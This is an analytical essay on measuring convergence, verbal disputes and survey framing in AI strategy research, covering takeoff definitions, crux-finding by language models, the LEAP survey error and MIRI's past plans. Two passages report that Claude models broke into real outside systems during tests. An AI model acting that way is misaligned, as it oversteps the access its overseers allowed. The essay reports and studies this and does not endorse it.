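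That gives some hope of narrowing the dispute, because evidence can bear on a causal claim more easily than on a value. Koçak and colleagues say the adversarial collaboration supports the same conclusion. However, the institute had asked its participants for probabilities, which gave moral disagreements little chance to appear. The podcast guests also left about 43% of their value premises implicit, so the language models had to infer them from the rest of the argument. People who agree that extinction would be terrible may still disagree about how much economic growth or freedom to give up to make it less likely, so values could matter more in disputes about slowing AI than in disputes about how dangerous it is.

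The same study found that pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. This fits the institute's impression that concerned people rely on longer arguments, but the difference is small.

### Can language models find their own cruxes?

Asking a language model what a decision depends on would be much cheaper than paying 22 people for eight weeks. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can at least do this for its own forecasts. They had models forecast the same event many times and compared the written reasoning. They counted a question as a crux if its answer differed between attempts and a different answer could have changed the forecast. Separately, they asked a model to name the cruxes in advance.

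The events were 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For one game, the model predicted that free throws might be a crux, but its actual forecasts were divided by questions such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The cruxes named in advance matched the real ones less often than if the two lists had been paired at random. Reading a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many cruxes. In the basketball games, nine attempts produced a median of 28 distinct cruxes.

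Reber and colleagues also describe CruxBench, a separate test that scores a model's proposed crux by how much a prediction market moves when people learn the answer. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for picking the moment at random.

These results come mostly from small models, and variation between one model's attempts differs from disagreement between people with different backgrounds. A model could be poor at predicting its own cruxes but good at spotting those of two human opponents. AI can also help people who do work together, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues report in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

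The institute's participants mostly proposed questions they thought would matter, which is closer to naming cruxes in advance. The method that worked best suggests they could instead write out their full reasoning separately and have someone compare it pair by pair to find the factual claims on which they differ.

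## Changes of vocabulary and framing

Two people should check that they actually disagree before looking for the facts behind their disagreement. They can argue for years over a difference in wording when they expect the same things to happen. A shared vocabulary can also lead them to believe they agree when their expectations differ. So when a field's vocabulary changes, an observer may think that views have changed even though nobody has changed their mind.

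### Verbal disputes

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, so that the trunk stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing from the squirrel's north to its east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. People who accept this distinction have nothing left to argue about, because they already agreed about how the man and the squirrel moved.

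A dispute is *verbal*, in Chalmers's sense, if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. His test for such disputes doesn't require anyone to define the word:

1. Ban the disputed term.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about.
3. If they find one, the dispute has real content, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

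Many disputes are partly verbal. Two people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to dispute if they can't use the word "planet". A dispute about whether someone is a murderer usually survives without the word "murderer", because people can still disagree about what that person did. Agreement can also be verbal, when people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it.

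The test has an exception. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. This could matter in arguments about whether the arrival of very capable AI will "go well", because people could agree on every prediction and still disagree about which future is better. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* also warns that calling a careful philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, since it implies that the debate was pointless.

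### Two meanings of "slow takeoff"

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. People have argued for years about whether it will be slow or fast. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) sets out two definitions of these speeds. Bostrom defined them by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining them by the order of economic events. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

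Suppose Ana and Ben both expect the world economy to double between the start of 2030 and the end of 2033, and to double again during 2034. Ana uses Christiano's definition and says takeoff will be slow, while Ben uses Bostrom's and says it won't be. If we ask them to forecast the economy without using the word "slow", they give the same answer, so they only seem to disagree.

Carl also says that takeoff will be slow, but he uses Bostrom's definition and expects AI's influence to grow over sixty years. A survey that asked "Will takeoff be slow?" would count Ana and Carl as agreeing. If it asked instead whether the world economy will double within a single year before 2040, Ana would say yes and Carl would say no. Their advice may well differ too. Carl might want to train a new generation of safety researchers, while Ana would want emergency plans within a few years.

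Christiano's definition has little to do with speed in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts applied the same rule to longer periods, looking for past cases in which the economy doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. World output appears to have doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. The rule therefore classifies this thousand-year doubling as a "fast" takeoff.

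The confusion has affected real discussions. In the comments on *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, one participant realized that they had taken "takeoff" to mean growth in AI's abilities while the other person meant growth in GDP. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon describes having long assumed that a slow takeoff takes more calendar time, but thinks it may well take less, because early AI systems in a gradual takeoff help to build later ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with graphs in which AI in the "slow" world is ahead of AI in the "fast" world at every point. A policymaker who hears "slow" may therefore conclude that there is plenty of time when there could be less than in a "fast" takeoff.

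### What is left of the dispute

The takeoff dispute is only partly about terminology. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano describes it without the label. He expects weaker AI systems to have transformed the world before anyone builds powerful AGI, while his opponents expect the world to look fairly normal until someone is about to gain a decisive advantage. A plan that relies on calm, functioning governments might work if his opponents are right but fail if he is.

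Sometimes one has to ban a second word. Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff seems to mean that AI has a larger impact "sooner". The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large impact to come later, counting from today. It comes earlier only relative to superintelligence. Without the word "sooner", the two could state each claim separately and see which they dispute.

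A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that takeoff can count as slow under the economic definition even if AI output triples every year. It assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is also 1, because total output then grows from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was close to zero and the total was about 1. With a little growth in human output, the economy has therefore doubled over the four years before the first one-year doubling starts, which meets the definition of slow takeoff.

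If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only 0.5, because the total then goes from 1.5 to 3. Over the previous four years the total grew only from about 1 to 1.5, so takeoff counts as fast unless human output also grew a lot. Someone who expects tripling and someone who expects quadrupling have fairly similar forecasts but would use opposite labels.

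The same commenter had once given a fast takeoff, by this definition, a 30% chance, and now gave it 40–50%. Nearly all of the new probability was in scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast, and the chance the commenter gave to a really abrupt jump had fallen below 10%. Someone following only the label would miss this and conclude that the commenter now expected a more sudden change.

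The discussion also turned up a crux that people can state without mentioning takeoff, namely how much AI and people complement each other by producing more together than they would separately. The commenter thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that one source of complementarity would by itself make takeoff clearly slow. Another participant thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, but said they would think a slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about this.

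### The translation test

A similar check works for changes over time. When a field adopts a new term, take the claims people made in the old vocabulary and restate them in the new one. Then ask three questions:

- Does anyone's credence in a claim differ?
- Does any conclusion follow now that didn't before, or the reverse?
- Does anyone recommend something different?

If the answer is no each time, only the wording has changed.

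In *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* (2022), Maas defined long-term AI governance as the study and shaping of governance systems that affect existing and future AI, in ways that "positively shape societal outcomes into the long-term future." In *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), he renamed the field and kept the definition almost word for word, except for the last clause, which changed the aim to helping the world choose the role of advanced AI in its future and "navigate the transition to that world."

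In 2022 he sorted research into first-order work on understanding the problem, second-order work on finding options, and third-order work on choosing between them. In 2023 he renamed these "problem-clarifying", "option-identifying" and "prescriptive" work. The new names are easier to remember, but by the translation test this is mostly a change of wording, because someone who accepted the old list wouldn't have to change any forecast or fund a different project.

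The aim in the last clause is a possible exception. Someone who cares only about the next thirty years could accept the 2023 aim but not the 2022 one, so the new name might attract different people. If they had different priorities, the field's advice could change later, but that would be because its membership had changed.

The names for the technology itself are a harder case, because replacing one with another can change the claim being made. "Superintelligence" and "AGI" describe what an AI system can do, while the newer term "transformative AI", as Maas defined it in 2022, describes what AI does to society, such as disruption on the scale of the industrial revolution. AI could transform society while remaining worse than people at many tasks, or it could match people at every task and change little because few organizations use it. Someone may therefore expect transformative AI in fifteen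 years but AGI only in forty. Not everyone who adopted the newer term necessarily changed their mind. Some may have used both terms for the same thing, and one would have to compare their forecasts to find out.

The result of the test can also vary from person to person. Raemon suggested replacing "slow" and "fast" takeoff with "smooth" and "sharp". This changes nothing for Ana, who already used Christiano's definition. But a policymaker who had thought "takeoff will be slow, so we have decades" would lose that reason for expecting decades, because a smooth takeoff can start soon and finish quickly.

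### When a new frame is progress

Maas's distinction between strategic clarity, consensus and coherence passes the test. Suppose a funder thinks that AI governance "lacks strategic clarity" and takes this to mean that people don't share a plan. The obvious response is to fund research until they do. Once the funder separates the three concepts, they can also consider supporting several well-developed plans that conflict on paper, as long as the projects don't seriously undo one another's work. The funder's forecasts about AI haven't changed, but their recommendation may have. This shows that the frame has content, even if the portfolio turns out to be a bad idea.

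A frame can also draw attention to a cause people had missed. Maas's 2022 overview lists structure as a source of AI risk alongside accident and misuse. Someone who thinks only about accidents and misuse will look for a careless developer or a malicious user. Adding structure makes it easier to see that competition could push careful, well-meaning companies into a dangerous race. If that person then supports a rule that binds all companies, the frame has changed what they recommend.

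Even a purely verbal choice can have consequences. Chalmers notes that what counts as "murder" or "marriage" under the law can matter a great deal to people's lives, and that words like "torture" affect attitudes whatever definition a philosopher prefers. If a law required a license for "frontier AI", companies would have good reason to argue about the term even if everyone agreed on what each model could do. An observer should count this as a dispute about how the law applies, not as evidence that people disagree about the danger.

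### Wording in surveys

Survey researchers define their terms to prevent such confusion, but this doesn't always work. For a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute carefully defined a threefold acceleration in AI progress in terms of how fast effective computing power grows. Some participants' written reasons still suggested that they had understood it differently.

Small differences in wording can change forecasts more than years of real events do. The 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though one would expect similar answers because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The 2016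 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found the same pattern.

Nobody knows exactly why. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people in the occupations group had just answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs. Some may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

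The format of a survey question also affects the forecast. Researchers asked how many years it would take for human-level AI to become 50% likely gave a combined answer of 17 years, while those asked for the probability at fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, gave answers that implied 34 years. If a survey switched from fixed dates to fixed probabilities from one year to the next, the forecast could move 17 years closer without anyone changing their mind. For comparison, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which many readers would take as a dramatic change in opinion.

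In this case opinion probably did change, because the survey asked the same questions both times. The forecast for occupations also moved 48 years earlier, and even the question format that produced the later date in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the combined forecast in 2022.

Comparisons between surveys are less reliable. In the series that began in 2016, HLMI stands for "high-level machine intelligence" and means machines that beat human workers at every task. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, it stands for "human-level machine intelligence" and means machines that beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The second standard is easier to meet, so even the same people should give an earlier date for it.

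*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a consistent shift toward earlier dates across surveys, starting from one published in 2016 that gave roughly a 50% chance of HLMI by midcentury. But the three surveys in the other series gave 2061 and 2060, both later than midcentury, and then 2047. That series shows a clear shift in 2023, but the longer trend is much less certain. The review does list framing effects among the limits of such surveys.

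### The question about rapid progress

In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized a question put to LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. But the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

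A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through the difference, and a simplified version goes like this. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The share she should expect on average is

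0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 34%

This is also her best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which uses squared error. If the institute used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely result. Neither answer is 23%, and her belief about AI is the same in both cases.

Panelists probably didn't do this calculation. The question filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. Some panelists may have given their own probability and others a share of votes, so the average of their answers is hard to interpret.

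The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers also defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true and that the panel's verdict gives the institute something definite to score. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings because each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that this was only one question out of 18, but considered it a key one and suggested also asking for a plain probability.

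Bouchard's main complaint was that the slow scenario was too ambitious for a minimum and could pull people's answers upward. It already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already come true. If readers disagree this much about how far the slow scenario is from the present, the same answer can express very different expectations. To measure how the choice of scenarios affected the results, the institute would have to give another group a different set.

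Keeping a question's wording fixed matters most when opinion changes only slightly. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's importance by 2040, the experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale that puts the rise of humans at 10. Different wording could easily have hidden or produced such a small change.

If a question needs correcting, the institute can ask half of the panel the old version and half the new one. Suppose the old version gives 23% in 2025 and 28% in 2027, and the new version gives 20% in 2027. Answers to the old version rose by 5 points, and the new wording lowers answers by 8 points. A reader who compared only the published figures, 23% and 20%, would wrongly think experts had come to see rapid progress as less likely.

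## How confusing the kinds produces false progress and false churn

A field churns when its views or advice keep changing without any gain in knowledge. False churn only looks like this, as when someone mistakes a new survey wording for a change of opinion. False progress is the opposite mistake of thinking a field has learned or settled something when it hasn't. Both mistakes usually come from using real evidence about one kind of convergence to draw a conclusion about another.

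### Progress that isn't there

People judge what a field thinks from the colleagues they talk to, and colleagues tend to agree with each other. A field might have 60 researchers, 20 of whom share a building. If 18 of those 20 favor a certain plan and 10 of the other 40 do, support is 90% in the building but only 47% in the field. A researcher who moves to the building after years elsewhere will see support among their colleagues rise from 25% to 90%, although nobody has changed their mind.

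Another mistake is to assume that people who give the same advice share the same understanding. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety institute, moved its focus to technical research. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant said they had come to favor technical research for somewhat different reasons than Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Yudkowsky concentrated his probabilities on certain developments, while the participant spread theirs more widely. An outsider who saw both support the same research might have assumed they expected the same future. As with the two groups that favored the Bloomfield Track, new evidence could have changed one person's advice and not the other's.

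People can also mistake a new term for a finding. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a 2013 LessWrong discussion, the computer scientist Wei Dai noticed that some people had started saying "AI control" instead of "Friendly AI", a term for AI that is safe and good for humanity. One of them explained that Bostrom was using the new term in his book and that "Friendliness" sounded silly. Wei Dai worried that "control" suggested an engineering problem that people could solve bit by bit, whereas he thought most of the difficulty was philosophical. He asked whether they disagreed about the name or the problem.

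It turned out to be both, since the other participant did expect gradual improvements to help a lot. But someone who saw only the new phrase spreading might have concluded that researchers had found the problem to be an engineering one. The translation test would have shown that the phrase was no evidence for that.

### Churn that isn't there

Advice can reverse because conditions changed, while the reasoning behind it stayed the same. Take the earlier choice between outside tests, worth 2 in either world, and a campaign worth 10 if other countries follow and −6 if they race ahead. A funder thinks it 40% likely that others would follow, and so recommends the tests. Then a second country adopts a rule like the one the campaign demands. Suppose the funder had thought this 45% likely in the world where others follow and 20% likely in the world where they race. By Bayes's rule,

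new credence = (0.4 × 0.45) / (0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.30 = 60%

| | Credence that others follow | Value of tests | Expected value of campaign | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 40% | 2 | 0.4 | Tests |
| After the event | 60% | 2 | 3.6 | Campaign |

The advice changes, even though the payoffs are the same and the funder still chooses the action with the higher expected value. The funder could have written down both recommendations beforehand. If the second country had not adopted the rule, the credence would have fallen to about 31% and the funder would have stayed with the tests.

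Being willing to switch also raises the funder's expected value. The funder gives the event a 30% chance overall, so switching if it happens has an expected value of 0.3 × 3.6 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.48, compared with 2 for funding the tests whatever happens. A field whose advice never changed would miss gains like this because it would not be using new evidence.

Anyone embarrassed by their old advice can say that circumstances changed. To check, we can ask whether they would have given the new advice then if they had known what was going to happen. A written statement from that time is the best evidence, because people easily persuade themselves that they would have known what to do.

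A field can also seem to have given up its earlier answers when it has only taken up new questions. In *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, Daniel (2020) asked Effective Altruism Forum users what researchers had discovered since 2015. Tobias Baumann replied that views on the future of AI had become much more diverse. He wrote that people in 2015 had focused on the views of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but by 2020 were also discussing how fast takeoff would be, whether to think of AI as a single agent, and how likely alignment was to succeed by default.

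Views can become more diverse without a consensus collapsing. Someone who agreed with Bostrom in 2015 that superintelligence could be catastrophic may still agree, and now also have a view on takeoff speeds. Some of the diversity surely was disagreement with the older view, and Baumann noted that many critiques of it dated from before 2015. We can find out how much of the diversity was disagreement by asking people the 2015 questions again.

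Newcomers can also make a group appear to have reversed its position. In *Ask MIRI Anything*, a public question-and-answer session from October 2016, a questioner said that MIRI's strategy had "changed dramatically". Nate Soares, who led MIRI, didn't think it had changed much in the last year. Jessica Taylor was leading a new research program, and staff were splitting their time between it and an agenda from 2014. Soares saw this as the natural result of hiring researchers with their own perspectives. If he was right, this was the same effect as in the earlier example of the ten newcomers.

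Soares had an interest in giving this answer, because MIRI was raising money that month. Whatever the reason, splitting the time did change what a donation paid for. The two were also comparing different periods. Soares looked back one year. The questioner recalled asking about MIRI's chances "two years ago", apparently in the LessWrong discussion just described, which was three years old.

### The plan of 2024

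*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts from April 2026, gives a good opportunity to sort real changes. Its author began by setting out "the plan" for AI safety as they had understood it in mid-2024:

1. Buy time, mainly through voluntary commitments by AI companies to stop or add protections if their models became dangerous. A less attractive alternative was to win the AI race by enough months to be able to slow down.
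2. Build AI that is powerful enough to speed up research, but not too powerful, and find ways to align or control it. The methods could be makeshift, as long as they worked on models that doubled or tripled researchers' productivity.
3. Use the AI's work to find technical and policy solutions that would make superintelligence go well. The author thought people had put the least effort into this step, and that many hoped to "wing it".

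The plan rested on four assumptions. Nobody could halt AI development soon, but there might be political will for conditional commitments. People couldn't solve alignment in time without AI's help. Fairly weak AI systems could provide a lot of that help. And people could specify the technical problems clearly enough to hand them to these systems.

In practice, this meant investing heavily in Anthropic, training people to evaluate models, and developing alignment methods for current systems. It also meant preparing projects that AI might later take on, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. The author thought the community had largely done this.

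In the second part of *Have we already lost?* the author explained what had gone wrong, and in the third part of *Have we already lost?* what had gone better than expected. The main changes can be sorted like this:

| Reported change since 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|
| Other companies adopted weaker safety policies than Anthropic's, and Anthropic loosened its own | Condition, and then the belief that voluntary commitments would hold |
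| AI progress is fast enough that almost all coding might be automated by 2028 | Belief |
| Ambitious technical research has mostly not paid off | Condition |
| Anthropic went from employing the largest share of AI safety talent to employing most of it | Condition |
| The US administration opposes "AI safety" | Condition |
| Anthropic's models caught up with OpenAI's | Condition, and then the belief that plans relying on Anthropic could work |
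| Makeshift alignment methods kept working on stronger models than some people expected | Belief |

No row contains a change of recommendation. The author had become more pessimistic about the old plan, but these posts only assess its prospects. The author left the new plan for a later post. Someone who reported in April that AI safety researchers had dropped the 2024 plan would have been guessing.

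Most of the assumptions also survived, though events damaged the hope for conditional commitments. The disappointing results of ambitious research fit the assumption that people need AI's help with alignment, and the success of makeshift methods fits the assumption that weaker systems can provide it. Someone could therefore have kept most of the 2024 reasoning and still wanted a different way to buy time.

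The row about talent is harder to interpret because the concentration of talent at Anthropic is partly a result of the plan, which was to invest heavily in the company. The author accepted that anyone who wanted Anthropic to win would have needed something like this, but worried about what would happen if the company was wrong on key questions or let profit distort its thinking.

The entries also need dates. The author wrote in April that nobody had seen models attempt deliberate sabotage inside AI companies or pursue particular goals coherently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) later described Claude models breaking into real outside systems during tests, recklessly but without trying to conceal it. Someone filling in the last row today might be less reassured because of this new evidence.

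One commenter felt that the 2024 plan was "the Constellation Plan", named after a research center in Berkeley, and not the plan of the whole field. The commenter added that Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, had put much of its work into making sure people could pursue other plans too. If that's right, saying that the field had a plan in 2024 reports false progress, and saying that the field's plan failed reports false churn, because people who had never relied on voluntary commitments had nothing to reverse.

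Other commenters were unsure what some of the author's claims meant. One claim was that the community doesn't really have an independent existence outside Anthropic. A reader objected that there are many other AI safety organizations, and that the author should just say so if the real complaint was that too many people were too friendly to the company. Another reader suggested it meant that only organizations close to Anthropic can still affect what happens. A third thought this second reading was false for policy work but plausible for technical work. These are different claims, and only some would give a funder a reason to act differently.

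### What did MIRI plan in 2016?

The sorting above was possible because the author had written down both the old plan and the changes. In another dispute from 2026, people couldn't agree on what the old plan had been.

The exchange began under *What just happened?*, a retrospective on AI alignment in which the researcher Richard Ngo argued that the field had given up much of its early clarity in pursuit of prestige. (*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* also discusses the retrospective.) One of his examples was that Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was only $500,000, although MIRI had understood the danger early. Wei Dai replied that MIRI had made a serious strategic mistake of its own by planning to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. He wrote that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for an attempt.

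Ngo asked for a source showing that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Wei Dai gave three reasons:

- MIRI had stated the plan around 2013.
- He couldn't remember or find a clear retraction until much later.
- A former MIRI researcher had told him, some time after 2016, that the institute had been trying to recruit people for a serious push toward AGI.

There is good evidence for the first of these. In the 2013 LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky said success most obviously meant "actually constructing an FAI", and thought it would be very dangerous for MIRI to be organized around anything less. Wei Dai pointed to his post from that year, *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, which asked how a small team could ever be confident enough in its answers to philosophical questions to build them into an AI. He told Yudkowsky he feared that MIRI would get the answers wrong and believe they were right,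 not that it would fail and waste its donors' money.

But even in 2013 MIRI's leaders didn't all have the same plan. Yudkowsky also said he wouldn't feel he had let donors down if others reused the work. Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before he moved to Open Philanthropy, doubted that the most likely route to success involved MIRI building most of a Friendly AI itself. That year he and Yudkowsky compromised on a mission statement under which MIRI would build such an AI "as necessary". Both men could accept the phrase, so we can't tell from it which of them was describing MIRI's plan.

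The answers from October 2016 don't settle the matter either. Taylor said MIRI's research was about how one would achieve a goal given some capability, as opposed to how to build a practical system. Another researcher said MIRI's main contributions were doing research that academia and industry wouldn't otherwise do, steering both toward aligned AI, and adding strategic knowledge. These answers make it less likely that MIRI was about to build anything, but a group that wanted to build an AI in fifteen years could have given the same ones. Soares's remark that little had changed covers only the year since 2015.

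Wei Dai accepted that by 2016 MIRI was moving away from an AI that would shape the whole future, toward a more limited one that would carry out a particular task, but he thought this made little difference to his argument. Whether MIRI's plan had changed depends partly on what counts as the same plan. MIRI may still have been planning to build a world-changing AI itself, but it was abandoning the plan to build one that would permanently look after humanity's interests.

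Ngo had another argument that didn't depend on the date. He thought MIRI's plan would fail gracefully, because its first step was to understand how agents work in general. If MIRI had managed that, it would have seen the strategic situation more clearly before it built anything. On this view, a larger grant would have bought useful research even if the old plan was still in place.

The surviving records fit both accounts, so which one a person accepts depends mostly on their starting assumption. Someone who assumes that a plan continues until its owner retracts it will agree with Wei Dai, and someone who wants evidence from 2016 itself will side with Ngo. A dated internal record of who was supposed to build what, and under which conditions, could have settled the question quickly.

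### Why counting insights doesn't measure convergence

Daniel's question about insights leads to a different confusion. He asked which major insights researchers had first found since 2015. His examples of earlier ones included longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority) and the idea that AI could have effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, which wouldn't go well by default.

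Baumann thought no insight since 2015 was both novel and major. He still saw significant progress, mostly from smaller insights and from people refining and spreading older ideas. Daniel later agreed that no single insight qualified, but he named three broader developments, including a wider range of concerns about AI. Stefan Schubert suggested that the early researchers may have been good enough to find most of the major insights quickly.

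"No major insights in five years" doesn't show that the field has stalled or that it has settled the big questions. Daniel's definition deliberately excludes the spread of earlier insights through the community, which is how a field comes to agree on an answer. If one researcher had worked out an important argument in 2014 and nearly everyone had accepted it by 2020, the count for those later years would be zero even though the field had converged a great deal. A new crucial consideration would add one to the count and might split researchers who used to agree.

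Early counts of insights from recent years also tend to be too low. Owen Cotton-Barratt described how an idea might begin as a joke, then become a serious suggestion that its inventor can't yet explain, then gain a few believers through conversation, and only after several more steps become widely accepted as major. Daniel dated an insight to shortly before the stage when a few people believe it. So an insight from 2019 might have existed in 2020 without anyone recognizing its importance.

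People also disagree about what is new. One disputed example is patient philanthropy, the idea that donors who care about the long run should often invest their money and give later. Baumann didn't count it as novel because the economist Robin Hanson had written about it in 2011 and Benjamin Franklin had arguably practiced it in 1790. Philip Trammell, who had developed the theory, and Carl Shulman then debated which parts of the argument predated 2015. Shulman relied partly on private discussions from 2008 to 2012, and Trammell asked him to publish any other old insights so that newcomers wouldn't have to rediscover them.

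*Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find* includes patient philanthropy in a list of sufficiently novel and useful ideas. It reports surprisingly few new ideas of that standard in the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. One reason for excluding an essay was that its moral or empirical assumptions differed too much from the author's own. For example, the author got little from an essay that assumed it is neutral to create additional lives, because the author found that assumption quite implausible. This is a sensible way to choose reading for someone who shares the author's outlook, but it lowers the count when contributors disagree with the author.

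The author offered several explanations for the result. The collection may exist to make the subject respectable in universities, new ideas may appear first in blog posts and working papers, or the easy discoveries may already have been made. The author favored the first and considered the evidence for the last weak.

A count of insights can still help a funder decide whether to pay for more searching. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, answered Daniel's question in terms closer to convergence. She listed several debates since 2015, including those about AI timelines and takeoff speeds, and said that none had produced definitive answers but all had helped her decide where money should go. She also wanted researchers to break the work into better-defined questions, which would narrow the dispute without adding to the count of insights.

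### A short audit

Someone who wants to know whether a field has converged or churned can avoid most of these errors by fixing four things before comparing two dates:

1. **The questions.** Use the list from the earlier date, and record new questions separately.
2. **The population.** Say who counts, and report people who answered both times separately from those who joined or left.
3. **The terms.** Restate old and new claims in the same words. In the 2013 discussion of MIRI's chances, one commenter thought its probability of success was low, yet gave at least a 10% and maybe a 50% chance that MIRI would have mattered if the future went well. Comparing one of those figures with a later estimate of the other would be meaningless.
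4. **The conditions.** Write down what the earlier advice assumed about companies, governments and technology, and ask people what they would advise if those things still held.

Suppose that in 2024 a survey asks 50 researchers whether a funder should support voluntary commitments by AI companies, and 35 say yes. Two years later the survey asks the same 50 people and 30 newcomers:

| Group | Yes in 2024 | Yes in 2026 |
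|---|---|---|
| Original 50 | 35 (70%) | 26 (52%) |
| 30 newcomers | | 10 (33%) |
| Everyone | 35 of 50 (70%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |

(The numbers are invented.) Support has fallen by 25 percentage points, but little of that drop comes from researchers changing their reasoning. Support fell by only 18 points among the original 50 researchers, so the newcomers account for the other 7. Asked what they would advise if the companies' policies had stayed as strict as people expected in 2024, 33 of the original 50 say they would still support the commitments. Changed conditions therefore explain 14 of the 18 points, and changes in reasoning explain the remaining 4.

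People may not know what they would have advised in a world that didn't happen, so advance commitments like those described earlier would be more reliable evidence. The 4 points are also a net figure. Two fewer supporters could mean that two people changed their minds, or that twelve gave up the view and ten others adopted it, so the survey results should also include how many people moved in each direction.

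## Which kind of convergence AI strategy could reasonably hope for

A funder can use an audit like this to learn whether the field has converged, but not whether to expect convergence. That depends largely on the questions, because nearly everyone accepts the answers to some once someone has produced the evidence, while others stay open however long people argue.

### What forces people to agree

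In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers argues that mathematicians and scientists agree more than philosophers do because their methods make even surprising conclusions hard to reject. A proof starts from axioms that nearly every mathematician accepts, and an experiment starts from observations that other labs can repeat. Chalmers calls a premise a *consensus premise* if the community thinks nobody can deny it without enormous drawbacks, and an argument *decisive* if it uses only consensus premises and equally secure inferences. Philosophers have very few decisive arguments for positive answers to their big questions.

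Most of their arguments have a premise that an opponent can reject without giving up much. Chalmers calls this *premise deniability*. Adding more arguments seldom helps, because someone who can reject each of five arguments this way can usually reject all five.

The same thing happens with evidence about AI. Everyone can accept that Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests in 2026. But to conclude from this that more capable models will try to seize power, one also has to assume that this kind of recklessness gets worse as models improve, and a skeptic can reject that assumption without disputing any of the facts.

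Premise deniability describes how people behave, so it doesn't show that the people who deny a premise are right. Chalmers also notes that arguments move people more when they start without a firm view. An argument that fails to persuade veterans of AI macrostrategy might therefore still persuade most newcomers, or officials who have never thought about the question.

### Which questions have a check

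The questions of AI macrostrategy differ in what could bring people to agree on them:

| What the answer depends on | Example | What could bring agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which countries make the machines needed for advanced chips? | Collecting the data |
| Deniable premises | Would an extra year of preparation make superintelligence safer? | Probably little before it arrives |
| Values | How much do future generations count compared with people alive today? | Discussion, sometimes, but not data alone |
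| Other people's reactions | Would rivals match a slowdown? | Trying it, though rivals may react differently next time |

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) shows how much can depend on values. He asks when superintelligence should arrive if we consider only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

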